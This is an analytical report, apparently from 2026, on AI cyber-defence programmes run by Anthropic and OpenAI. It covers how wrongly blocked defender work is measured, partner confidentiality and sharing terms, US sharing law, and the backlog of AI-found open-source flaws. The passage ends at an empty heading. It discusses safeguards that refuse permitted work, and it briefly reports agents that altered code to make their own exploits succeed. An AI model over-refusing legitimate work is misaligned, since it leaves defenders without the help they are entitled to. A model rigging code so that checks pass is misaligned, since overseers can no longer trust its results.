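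To measure wrongful blocks, a developer would need a representative set of legitimate tasks from defenders and a count of how many its safeguards interrupted. The set should include long tasks, because even a low error rate per step can make an interruption likely over many steps. If a filter wrongly stops 0.5% of an agent's steps, independently of one another, it has about a 63% chance of interrupting a 200-step task at least once. In December Anthropic still warned approved users that its safeguards might refuse or block permitted work while it reduced false positives, but it gave no rate.

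### How much of this came from feedback?

The evidence ranges from promises to listen to changes that the developer credits to its users.

| Plan or change | Connection to users' experience | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refines safeguards on Opus before releasing stronger models | Announced in April | Stated intention |
| OpenAI widens Astra's cyber access after watching alpha testers | Announced in September | Stated intention |
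| Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters | Followed defenders' complaints and the Hugging Face incident | Change after feedback |
| Anthropic's tiers reduce blocks for approved work | Followed complaints about blocked work | Change after feedback |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses less than GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI says it addresses researchers' feedback | Change attributed to feedback |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Anthropic says it designed them with more than 100 customers | Change attributed to feedback |

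A stated intention is weak evidence because it is easy to make and doesn't commit the company to a particular result. A change that follows complaints is stronger evidence, but the company may have had other reasons for it. OpenAI sees sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini, so it would have wanted a less restrictive product even without complaints from existing users.

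A developer's own statement that feedback led to a change is more direct evidence, although companies like to appear responsive. OpenAI did not publish the researchers' complaints or explain which ones changed the training. The evidence that feedback shaped Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is stronger because customers' accounts agree with Anthropic's. In statements on Anthropic's page, one bank, evidently Wells Fargo, says it helped shape the safeguards, and FIS, a Glasswing participant, says alerts will go straight to its own security team. Anthropic selected these statements, but they match specific parts of the design.

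The best-documented response to feedback therefore concerns data storage, not refusals. Bargaining power may be part of the reason. If a bank cannot legally accept a data policy, it can decline to use the model, and Anthropic loses the business. A researcher who gets an unnecessary refusal can complain but has much less business to withhold.

### Whose experience is missing?

Anthropic's consultation on data included a quarter of the Fortune 100, every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and organisations in healthcare and the public sector. But the companies most likely to take part in such talks have lawyers, compliance staff and an account manager at Anthropic. A municipal water company might worry more about whether anyone has time to read the alerts than about who holds the encryption keys.

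Access rules further narrow the range of experience that reaches the developer. Individuals cannot join Anthropic's Red Team tier, so independent researchers cannot report first-hand on what its safeguards still block. People who use an output-only product never write a prompt. If the product returns a poor patch, they will probably complain to the firm that sold it, which decides what to pass on to the developer.

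Developers can easily overlook participants who leave. Hugging Face's responders switched to a different model when Anthropic's refused, and their experience became known because the incident was famous. A small firm that does the same without publicity may never appear in a survey. If only the remaining participants answer, a developer could conclude that its safeguards are less disruptive than they are.

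Participants' feedback is also biased in the other direction, towards looser safeguards. In May OpenAI hoped that partners would show it where safeguards needed tightening, as well as where its models could help. But participants have little reason to ask for more refusals, because they notice when a filter wrongly stops their requests and rarely notice when it prevents an attack on somebody else. The people such an attack would harm are mostly outside the programme. The developer learns about the risks to them mainly through its own monitoring and from evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests what the safeguards let through.

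## What may participating firms share with one another and with outsiders?

A participant's experience can help other firms as well as the model's developer. If a hospital uses the model to find a flaw in its records software, other hospitals running that software would want to know. The hospital's agreement with the model's developer determines whether it may tell them, and how much it can safely share depends on the kind of information.

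### Four kinds of information

Details of an unpatched flaw are the most dangerous information to share. The software's maintainer needs them to fix the flaw, and other users could switch off the affected feature while they wait, but each extra recipient might leak them. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the details before the patch arrives, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten recipients and about 87% with 200, roughly the number of Glasswing partners after June. A warning that contains only the protective step, such as "turn off remote viewing until the next update", is safer, although it still gives an attacker a hint about where to look.

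A firm can describe a pattern of flaws without revealing where its own are. The old Firefox bug in HTML tables, for instance, came from a row count that could grow too large for its 16-bit field. Any browser maker who hears about it can check its own code for small counters that a web page can overflow. Attackers can run the same search, and they will find the most flaws in software whose makers never heard the advice or had no time to act on it.

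Working methods and tools include the instructions that get good results from a model and the harness that runs the search. Cloudflare spent months developing its own, and sharing them helps firms that cannot do the same. But an attacker with a capable open-weight model could use a shared harness on other people's code, and the firm that built it gives away something it might have sold.

Even a firm's participation is sensitive information. Disclosing it helps other firms in the same industry know whom to ask for advice, and gives a security vendor publicity. But it also lets attackers learn which company probably holds a list of unpatched flaws and an account with few safeguards.

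### Glasswing's confidentiality terms

At launch in April, Anthropic wanted partners to share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able". Their contracts for the model also contained confidentiality terms. Babu reports in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Reuters) that partners had wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them.

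Accounts of the original terms differ. Quartz reported that partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Critics spoke of a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information secret. Anthropic replied that "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA", only protections within the agreements partners had signed. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a confidentiality clause in a larger contract is as binding as a separate NDA. The press reports only paraphrase the clauses, so their exact scope is unclear.

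The original terms evidently allowed some publicity. Mozilla announced its 271 Firefox fixes on 21 April, although Anthropic lists it as an external tester, so it may have had different terms. On 13 May, Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 vulnerabilities covering 75 defects, compared with fewer than five vulnerabilities in a typical month, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Both companies were writing about their own products. The original terms probably mattered more for flaws in software that a partner used but did not make, and for the methods it had developed.

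In the week of 11 May, Anthropic began telling partners that it had loosened its terms. Partners could now generally say that they belonged to Glasswing, and could decide for themselves whether to share findings, best practices, tools or code from the programme. Babu lists the permitted recipients as security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public.

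Partners still had to follow the norms of responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure. A partner could therefore warn a supplier's other customers about a serious flaw, but could not publish a working exploit while those customers were still exposed.

### Gottheimer's letter

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to object to the original terms. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) reproduces the letter in full.

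By Gottheimer's count, only about forty organisations were participating. Many others depend on the same software but may never get access to the model, or may lack the money and staff to use it. A participant's warning could be their only chance to hear of a flaw before an attacker uses it, so he concluded that no contract should stop a participant from giving one. He accepted that someone should vet the recipients, and asked that participants be allowed to share with "trusted" organisations, a narrower permission than Anthropic gave.

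Anthropic replied that partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset, and that it had adapted the terms as the programme matured. This reasonably explains why the terms existed. A bank that fears exposure may tell nobody what it has found, so a promise of secrecy can increase sharing inside a small group. But that fear only justifies letting the bank keep its own findings private, not stopping another partner from disclosing a flaw of its own.

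The May terms largely satisfy both sides because the partner that made a finding decides whether to share it. They are less clear about information that one partner receives from another. If a bank tells another Glasswing partner about a weakness in its payment system, it will want that partner to keep it confidential, but the reports do not show whether Anthropic's agreements guarantee this.

Anthropic started telling partners about the change the week before Gottheimer reportedly sent his letter, though his office suggested that the letter had led to it. The printed letter is undated, but Quartz reported that he sent it on Monday 18 May, the day his office published it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats* notes that the Wall Street Journal first reported the new terms on the same day. A letter sent on the 18th cannot have prompted the decision,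 but his office may have raised the matter privately beforehand. Quartz reported that other people had also pressed for a change.

Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security Technology suggested a different motive in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings*. She found it more believable that Anthropic was reacting to OpenAI's launch of Daybreak. The timing makes this possible, but Zhang offered no evidence from inside either company.

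### A flaw shared by a large hospital and a small clinic

Gottheimer gave the example of a large utility or hospital warning smaller organisations that run similar systems. Suppose a large hospital in Glasswing finds a flaw in the program its doctors use to view X-rays, and a three-doctor clinic nearby uses the same program. The revision changed the terms on which the hospital could warn the clinic. Few hospitals can have faced this problem under the original terms, because healthcare was poorly represented in Glasswing before June.

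| What the hospital wants to do | Original terms | Terms since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask another partner whether it has seen the flaw | Allowed, as far as each was "able" | Allowed |
| Report the flaw to the program's maker | Probably allowed, since Glasswing existed to get flaws fixed | Allowed |
| Warn the clinic before there is a patch | Apparently forbidden | Allowed, without details that would help an attacker |
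| Ask a healthcare industry body to warn other users | Apparently forbidden | Allowed, on the same condition |
| Publish a technical account once users have installed the patch | Unclear | Allowed |

Under the original terms, the clinic would probably have learned of the flaw when the maker released an update, which it might have installed weeks later. The new terms allow the hospital to phone the clinic on the first day and tell it to disconnect the viewer from the internet.

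But the hospital can warn the clinic directly only if it knows that the clinic uses the program. Zhang raised this objection in May, asking how outsiders could know which organisations have the same vulnerability. The maker has a list of customers, and an industry body may be able to reach most clinics in the region, so the hospital will often do better to send the warning through one of them. If the maker is slow or denies the problem, the industry body is the better choice.

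The clinic also needs a message it can act on. If it has no security staff, a technical report would help little, but an instruction to change one setting could protect it within minutes. Larger recipients may instead struggle with the number of reports. Jacob Warner of Xcape, an IT company, told Security Boulevard that the new terms could produce more complex AI-generated reports than human teams can check by hand. He advised organisations to set up a fixed channel for such reports and to insist on a proof of concept that a machine can run.

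Finally, the revised terms would let the hospital stay silent. Zhang called the phrase "at its own discretion" a "major gray area", because no law or industry convention explains how a partner should use that discretion. A cautious hospital lawyer could decide that a warning might offend the supplier or expose the hospital to a lawsuit.

Permission to share a finding doesn't include permission to share the model. To scan the clinic's network as a service, the hospital would need Anthropic's separate approval for outside work.

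### What participants have actually shared

Anthropic has given other defenders tools as well as reports of flaws. In its May update, it offered qualifying customers' security teams tools that it and its partners had used with Mythos Preview: a set of "skills" (written instructions for repeated jobs), a scanning harness and a threat model builder.

Teams had to request these tools, which let Anthropic check who was asking. It intended them for use with its public models, so a firm outside Glasswing could copy much of the partners' method without access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* labels two skills, one for triage and one for patching, as open source. An attacker has little use for the patching skill but more for the triage skill, because it confirms whether a flaw is exploitable.

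The skills are also the best evidence that partners exchanged anything with each other. Anthropic described them as skills "we and our partners have built and shared". In June it claimed that each member had begun sharing information and best practices with other partners within the first weeks, but it gave no example of a partner that had changed its search on another's advice.

Cisco published its Foundry Security Spec, which explains how to build an evaluation system similar to Cisco's own. Another company still has to build and run the system, but it can start from a tested design. Cloudflare and Mozilla published accounts that help other companies in a similar way. For example, Cloudflare's agents altered code to make their own exploits work, and a team that reads about this can forbid it before its first scan. Anyone can read these accounts, including firms that no participant would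 think to contact.

It is less certain how often participants have warned others about specific flaws. American Banker wrote that JPMorgan Chase, the only bank among the named launch partners, could now formally pass Mythos findings to community and regional banks for the first time. Quartz, citing its own earlier reporting, wrote that findings were already reaching such banks. Perhaps the earlier warnings were informal, or came from banks whose terms differed. Neither article gives the number of flaws shared or names a bank that received a warning. Private warnings are probably hard for outsiders to see, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence about how many there have been.

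Participants vary in how openly they discuss their membership. When Anthropic enlarged Glasswing in June, it declined to name the new organisations or their countries, but the Financial Times reported that they came from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and eight other countries, according to IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ*. Rubrik, a data management company, announced that it was in the group and would use the model on its own code. A company selling to security-conscious customers has a reason to advertise its membership, but a water utility that did so would attract attackers and gain few customers.

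### Is there a regular forum?

Anthropic's announcements mention sharing between partners but do not name any regular meeting, mailing list or shared database. Partners may have a private one. If they do not, they depend on personal contacts and whatever Anthropic chooses to pass along.

Personal contacts work less well as a programme grows. Fifty partners form 1,225 possible pairs and 200 partners form 19,900, so no security team can keep in touch with everyone who might have useful advice. Security chiefs at large technology companies and banks probably know each other, but a power company that joined in June may know none of them. It may not know whom to ask either, because Anthropic does not publish the list of partners.

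In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and government, might eventually be best placed to run this work. Such a body could run a forum that did not depend on one AI company's customer list and could admit participants from OpenAI's and Google's programmes, who face many of the same problems. By October, Anthropic had instead merged Glasswing into its own verification programme.

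The merger made sharing among participants harder to organise, because Glasswing was a group of selected partners with a shared purpose, while the verification programme is open to any qualifying applicant. Anthropic's help page for the new programme allows independent bug bounty work and coordinated disclosure but sets no terms for sharing between participants. It is unclear whether new participants get the same explicit permission to share tools and findings that Glasswing partners received in May.

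### What OpenAI's participants may share

Gottheimer urged OpenAI to let participants in Trusted Access for Cyber share information about serious vulnerabilities, ways of exploiting them and risks of misuse. He did not claim that OpenAI had a clause forbidding this. OpenAI's published ban on resale and sharing concerns access to the models. TechRadar reported that OpenAI also uses "approved-use restrictions" and "legal attestations" (formal declarations by the customer). It is unclear whether these declarations limit what participants may tell others about their findings.

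Some firms can evidently disclose their membership. The security company Darktrace announced that it had joined the Daybreak partner programme, through which it would explore building OpenAI's models into its products. OpenAI has also published statements from several other firms. But in September it declined to name the companies testing GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities, so early access to the strongest models can still be confidential.

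TechRadar wrote that Daybreak gives participants "access to a pool of shared knowledge", without explaining what the pool contains or who adds to it. It could contain guides written by OpenAI, lessons from other participants or both. OpenAI's page for partners is more specific and offers work with the company's technical staff to develop and check new defensive workflows.

Lessons can also spread through OpenAI's products. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools* describes how OpenAI used lessons from its own and customers' work to update Codex Security, an agent that finds flaws and helps to patch them. If a bank's engineers tell OpenAI that the agent keeps reporting a harmless pattern as a flaw, OpenAI can correct this for every customer. Small firms can then benefit without the bank revealing its name to them. However, OpenAI decides which lessons to include,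 and the small firms cannot ask the bank how it handled a difficult case.

### Sector centres and the 2015 Act

Many industries already have an information sharing and analysis centre, a membership body that collects security warnings from firms in one sector, such as banking or healthcare, and passes them to its other members. The May terms explicitly allow Glasswing partners to share with industry bodies, so the hospital could use such a centre to reach clinics it does not know about. Small organisations that have not joined may still miss the warning.

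In the United States, these exchanges rely heavily on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act enables companies to share threat information voluntarily with the government and each other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Without it, a company's lawyers might worry that exchanging information with competitors could lead to an antitrust case, a claim that the companies are restricting competition. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists an exemption from antitrust liability for such sharing among the Act's main protections.

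The Act also lets a firm share cybersecurity information without losing trade secret protection or the confidentiality of legal advice. If the firm shares it with a government agency, the public cannot obtain it through freedom of information requests, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) argues that these protections let organisations share information without fear of crippling litigation.

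The protection applies to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". A warning about a vulnerability in shared software fits these terms fairly easily. A tip on how to divide a codebase among fifty agents is harder to classify, so a careful lawyer might treat the two differently. The Act would also have done little to loosen Glasswing's original terms, because it protects voluntary sharing but does not release a company from a contractual promise of confidentiality. Partners in Germany or Japan must also consider their own countries' laws.

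Congress has repeatedly extended the Act for short periods. It expired at the end of September 2025, and in November Congress restored it until 30 January 2026. After a second lapse, President Trump signed another extension on 3 February, which applied retroactively and ran to 30 September. A stopgap funding law then extended it to 11 December 2026. A longer renewal has support in both parties, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held it up because he wants to address free speech concerns.

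A ten-year renewal of the cyber sharing law was pending in November. The House had included an extension through 2035 in its annual defence bill, and 35 business associations urged congressional leaders to keep it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the bill was stuck in the Senate, where a vote to begin debate had failed in July.

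Short extensions can discourage sharing even while the Act is in force. A company may need months to negotiate an agreement with its competitors and train staff to use it. During the earlier two-month extension, Cybersecurity Dive observed that companies that had stopped sharing might not want to resume with another deadline so close. A Glasswing partner deciding in December whether to join a new exchange would have had the same reason to hesitate.

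### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026, the US government added a channel specifically for flaws found with AI. Through this clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, government agencies and companies coordinate finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency run it under an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Companies take part voluntarily, and early Treasury statements suggest an initial focus on finance.

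In August, the cybersecurity agency and the Treasury introduced Gold Eagle software that takes in vulnerability reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Suitable reports then become cases on the agency's existing platform for coordinated disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. This could work better than bilateral sharing if, for example, three banks find the same flaw in one supplier's software. Each can report it to the clearinghouse, which can combine the reports without any bank revealing its weakness to the other two.

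The same arrangement puts details of many unpatched flaws in one place, where a thief could steal them all at once. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) said Anthropic was expected to take part, but noted that at the launch the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would oversee daily operations. A company would want to know both before reporting a dangerous flaw.

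Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts considered the government's claims for Gold Eagle overblown, though it might help organisations decide what to patch first. Industry associations told House leaders in July that the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 Act's protections, so another lapse in the Act could make companies reluctant to report.

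### How competition limits candour

Even with legal protection, firms have commercial reasons to stay silent. Among Glasswing's launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud computing, and Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products. Google also runs a rival programme. If one security vendor admits that its firewall has 200 unpatched flaws, its competitors could use the admission to win customers, even if their own firewalls are no better.

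Customers of a common supplier are more likely to share findings candidly than companies selling rival products, because they have less to lose. Two banks compete for depositors, but neither gains much if the other's payment supplier is hacked, and they may both use that supplier. Hospitals running the same X-ray viewer are in a similar position. The supplier may be less enthusiastic, since it would prefer to announce the flaw itself once a patch is ready.

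Competition has a mixed effect on how firms share methods. Cloudflare sells a service based on its harness, yet it published instructions for building a harness. The instructions advertise its expertise, and many readers will find it easier to buy the service. Cloudflare also publicly compared Mythos Preview with rival models, but it withheld the counts that would have helped other firms choose between them.

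Lessons from failures are probably the hardest to obtain. A firm whose agent damaged a live system could help others avoid the same mistake, but it would have to admit the damage to customers and perhaps to regulators. A sector centre can help by removing the firm's name before passing on the lesson. This works well for one hospital among hundreds but less well for a large cloud provider, because competitors can often guess which company a description fits.

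## How do findings get from the programme to the people who must fix the software?

A bank that finds a flaw in its payment system can ask its own engineers to fix it. If the flaw is in a shared library such as FFmpeg, the bank depends on maintainers who may have no connection with the programme. Participants have published little about how they hand over findings, so the best evidence comes from Anthropic's own scan of open-source software.

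### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

The model first produces candidates, Anthropic's term for distinct crashes or theories about a vulnerability that nobody has checked yet. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real and rates its severity. If the problem is real, the firm writes a private report for the maintainers.

Maintainers may disagree with that report. Anthropic (2026) explains that projects often have their own severity rules, which the model doesn't have when it rates a flaw, so one project may call a bug critical and another low. A maintainer may also decide not to fix a real bug, for instance because it affects code that attackers can't normally reach. Anthropic still counts such a bug as a true positive. This helps explain why curl's maintainer rejected most of the reports he had judged, even though the firms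 confirm 94% of what they review.

If the maintainers agree, they write and release a patch. They also decide whether to publish an advisory, a public notice of the flaw that often has a CVE number. Users then have to install the new version. Some maintainers ask Anthropic to skip the outside review and send them the model's findings directly, which is faster, but they then have to check the findings themselves.

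### Why the lessons stay private for months

Under the usual 90-day limit, the details of a flaw discovered on 1 June stay private until 30 August. If the maintainers patch it on 15 June, the finder can publish about 45 days later, on 30 July.

The 45 days give users time to install the patch, but protect them less than they used to. An attacker can compare the old and new code to find what the patch fixed, and SecurityWeek quotes the Linux Foundation warning that AI makes this much faster. In June, the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* described a test by Anthropic's security team in which Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

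The same wait delays what other defenders can learn from the programme. A useful account of how a model found something that older tools had missed usually needs a real example, which may still be dangerous to publish. Anthropic gave this as its reason for publishing mostly totals in May. Lessons can also become outdated during the wait. Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for Glasswing partners nine weeks after the project began, less than one 90-day period.

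### The open-source scan in May

By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model identified 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) were both real and severe.

Anthropic applied that share to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 severe flaws.

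The projection assumes that the 1,752 findings in the sample were typical of the rest. They may not have been, because Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings and did not describe the sample as random. If the other 4,450 were real and severe at only half the rate, the total would be about 2,480. But the projection also leaves out the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low, some of which were probably more severe than rated. In a comparison that Anthropic published in November, the outside firms raised 35 of 404 "medium" ratings to high or critical.

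In the November comparison, the firms agreed with the model that 1,373 of 1,430 findings were severe (96%), whereas in May only 69% of the real flaws had kept a severe rating. The higher figure doesn't show that the model had become better at judging severity, because the November comparison covers only findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report, and flaws that the firms downgraded were less likely to be among them.

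### From 530 reports to 75 patches

In May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 severe flaws to maintainers. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed severe flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%, and 65 of the patched flaws had public advisories.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many reports were still well within the 90-day period. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for the patch itself and may miss it. Finally, maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, and Anthropic was adding to them.

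Anthropic also said that severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average. This probably makes the process look faster than it is, because the average excludes unpatched flaws.

By November the first reason was much weaker. The table compares the totals for flaws of every severity, using the May figures from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* and Anthropic's later count. The November column includes findings from other Claude models.

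| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those months, Anthropic reported about 21 more flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three. At that patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent nothing more. This estimate is rough because it misses unannounced fixes and includes bugs that maintainers have decided not to fix.

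In November, the 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for these reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch. Some may have been duplicates that Anthropic later removed, which would lower this percentage. Still, reports being too recent is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Outside review has also fallen behind. According to The Geek's Russian-language report *Anthropic запустила бесплатный сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода*, Anthropic had more than 29,000 suspected flaws in early October and had reviewed about 6,000 of them. By 2 November, the number of suspected flaws had risen by almost 9,000, but the number reviewed had risen by only a few hundred. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the flaws that it or the firms have confirmed.

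Anthropic also lowered its October total of unreviewed reports to maintainers, from nearly 5,000 to 3,225 a month later. It explains that many of the reports duplicated its other findings and that it had withdrawn some. Maintainers had presumably spent time on some of the duplicates.

### What maintainers say

Anthropic acknowledges that several maintainers told it they were severely short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they could design patches. If Anthropic holds back a flaw, anyone else who finds it can still exploit it, but reporting the flaw doesn't protect anyone if maintainers don't have time to read the report.

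Anthropic is only one source of these reports. The Atlantic Council noted that curl's lead developer was receiving security reports at twice the rate of a year earlier. The Apache Software Foundation's security and tooling teams complain in *Security scanning at Foundation scale* that anyone can point a capable model at some code and forward whatever it produces. Even good reports can take more time to review than a project has.

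Many bad reports describe a real bug but misunderstand what the project is supposed to protect against. One maintainer quoted on *From the maintainers*, a page by the security firm Trail of Bits, said AI-generated reports from other sources were usually right about the bug and "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". Another complained of countless people running AI audits and reporting every nit-pick. Trail of Bits selected these anonymous comments to promote its service, so the praise for its work is weak evidence. The complaints about other reports are more credible because Apache describes the same problem.

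Some maintainers think the reports have improved. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used cryptography library, called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling". In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), he said Anthropic's reports were as good as those written by people, and sometimes better. He especially valued a working exploit, because an engineer can run it to confirm the flaw right away.

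Projects can make reports more useful by writing down their assumptions. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) found that models rate everything as critical unless given guidance, and that one cryptography project's security documentation greatly reduced false positives. Apache had 75 project committees work through threat models before it scanned their code. The threat models made each scan about a fifth cheaper and kept out many findings that the projects would have dismissed, but maintainers had to do this work before they received any reports.

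### Why companies can fix their own code faster

Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 since Anthropic's scan began. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to who does the work. A company can order its staff to fix its own code, but open-source projects often rely on volunteers, who must first receive a private report and agree with it.

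Anthropic did not publish how many flaws those customers had found, so the shares fixed cannot be compared. The customers' flaws may also have been easier to fix.

Volunteers can sometimes fix flaws quickly. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, fixed eight within hours of a private report from Trail of Bits. One flaw could have let a saved cookie, the small file that often keeps a user logged in, apply to more websites after the program reloaded it. Large companies can struggle too, as Bank of America's use of 1,000 extra contractors suggests.

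A company that fixes its own website protects its users as soon as it deploys the fix. But a library's maintainers have to avoid breaking the programs that use the library, and then wait for the makers of those programs to adopt the fix.

### Money and free scans

In June, Anthropic said it would move its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting patches installed. In October, it acknowledged that risk had not yet fallen enough.

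Alpha-Omega, a fund at the Linux Foundation, pays for security work on open-source projects. Besides Anthropic's earlier donation, it helps manage $12.5 million from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others, according to daily.dev's *Linux Foundation announces $12.5M for open source security*. The money is meant to pay for tools and help with triage. One result is that Alpha-Omega gave Apache early Mythos scans of two projects and a tool for writing threat models.

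Apache then joined Glasswing and used Mythos 5 to scan 230 repositories in three days in August. Each finding came with a separately reviewed draft patch. Apache reported few false positives and some critical flaws, and said repairs were under way. It gave no counts, so outsiders can't tell how many flaws it has fixed.

Anthropic wants its $35 million Defender Advantage Fund to support patching and automation, and to help make software resistant to whole classes of attack. It planned to begin with a few large pilot grants, but as of August it had not named any recipients or announced any results.

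OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service, sends findings to maintainers without human review. About 240 projects had applied by 9 October, according to Root.cz's Czech report *Anthropic má bezplatný test zranitelností pro open source software*. Maintainers can tell the scanner what to test and how to rate severity, and can pause the reports. An unreviewed finding has no compulsory 90-day deadline, but a 90-day period may begin when Anthropic tells the maintainers that it has confirmed the finding.

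Before launch, professional testers checked 97 findings from 48 projects that an early version of the service had rated high or critical. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong. This is a good result for severe findings, but it doesn't show how reliable findings rated medium or low are. Anthropic says the service is meant for teams that already keep up with verified severe reports, so it does little for the most overloaded projects.

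The scanner may be more useful when one change protects against many flaws. In TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, Anthropic argues that projects should stop strangers from reaching code they don't need, because this reduces the danger from every unknown flaw in that code. It tested the idea on 25 projects. OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, let strangers reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before checking whether the feature was switched on. After Anthropic's report, the OpenSSH team changed its software so that about 20% of the code is no longer reachable before login. Anthropic plans to add this method to OSS Scanner.

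### Patches with the report

OpenAI and Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, a programme that gives maintainers an engineer's help as well as a model. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers check findings before maintainers see them and help develop patches and tests. Each selected project gets a full week of an engineer's time.

The first week, in June, covered 19 projects. Trail of Bits submitted 64 sets of code changes, and maintainers had accepted 37 of them when it published its account. Some changes added features or tests rather than fixing security flaws.

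By early November, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Maintainers had accepted patches for 472 of them (23%) and had yet to decide on patches for another 207. The remaining 1,376, about two-thirds of the total, had no patch yet, even though the programme had set out to deliver patches.

The 23% is nearly twice the share in Anthropic's scan. Sending an engineer and a ready patch probably helps, but the projects had also applied for this help, and Trail of Bits' total may include less serious bugs that are easier to fix. Expanding the programme would require many more engineers. At one week per project, the 680 projects that had received reports from Anthropic by November would take one engineer about 13 years.

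### Joint efforts to coordinate repairs

If five companies scan the same library, its maintainers may receive five reports of one flaw and several conflicting patches. Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June, is supposed to prevent this. Its members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. They share one response team and one disclosure process, and contribute money or engineers. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will release the fix itself.

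Some open-source developers were suspicious. On a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), Eli Schwartz, who works on Gentoo Linux, wrote that he had heard Akrites would publish its own fixed version whenever a project was too slow. David Wheeler replied on the list that this applied only when a package had no active maintainer. That answers the objection as long as everyone agrees on who counts as active, but a volunteer who takes two months to reply might be busy or might have left.

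Another participant in the Openwall thread worried that Akrites would duplicate the "distros" list, a private channel where makers of Linux distributions already prepare together for new flaws. One reply was that the two work at different stages, since Akrites is also involved from the moment a report comes in.

The US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse has a similar purpose, but anyone can report a flaw to it. The White House (2026) also wanted it to reduce duplicate scanning. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that it overlaps with Akrites and with Athena, a third scheme led by the security company Chainguard. The US cybersecurity agency responds in GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts rather than replacing them. But if the three schemes don't exchange reports, maintainers could again receive several reports of the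 same flaw.

The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but it gave no numbers. Akrites set no numerical target in its launch announcement, and it is unclear how many repairs either effort has completed.

The Atlantic Council argues that reporting flaws is unlikely to secure open-source software if nobody looks after the projects themselves. A project with one exhausted maintainer will struggle again with the next report, even if Akrites helped with the last one. Of these efforts, Patch the Planet comes closest to addressing this, because its engineers also leave tests and security checks that the project can keep using.

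### Getting users to install the patch

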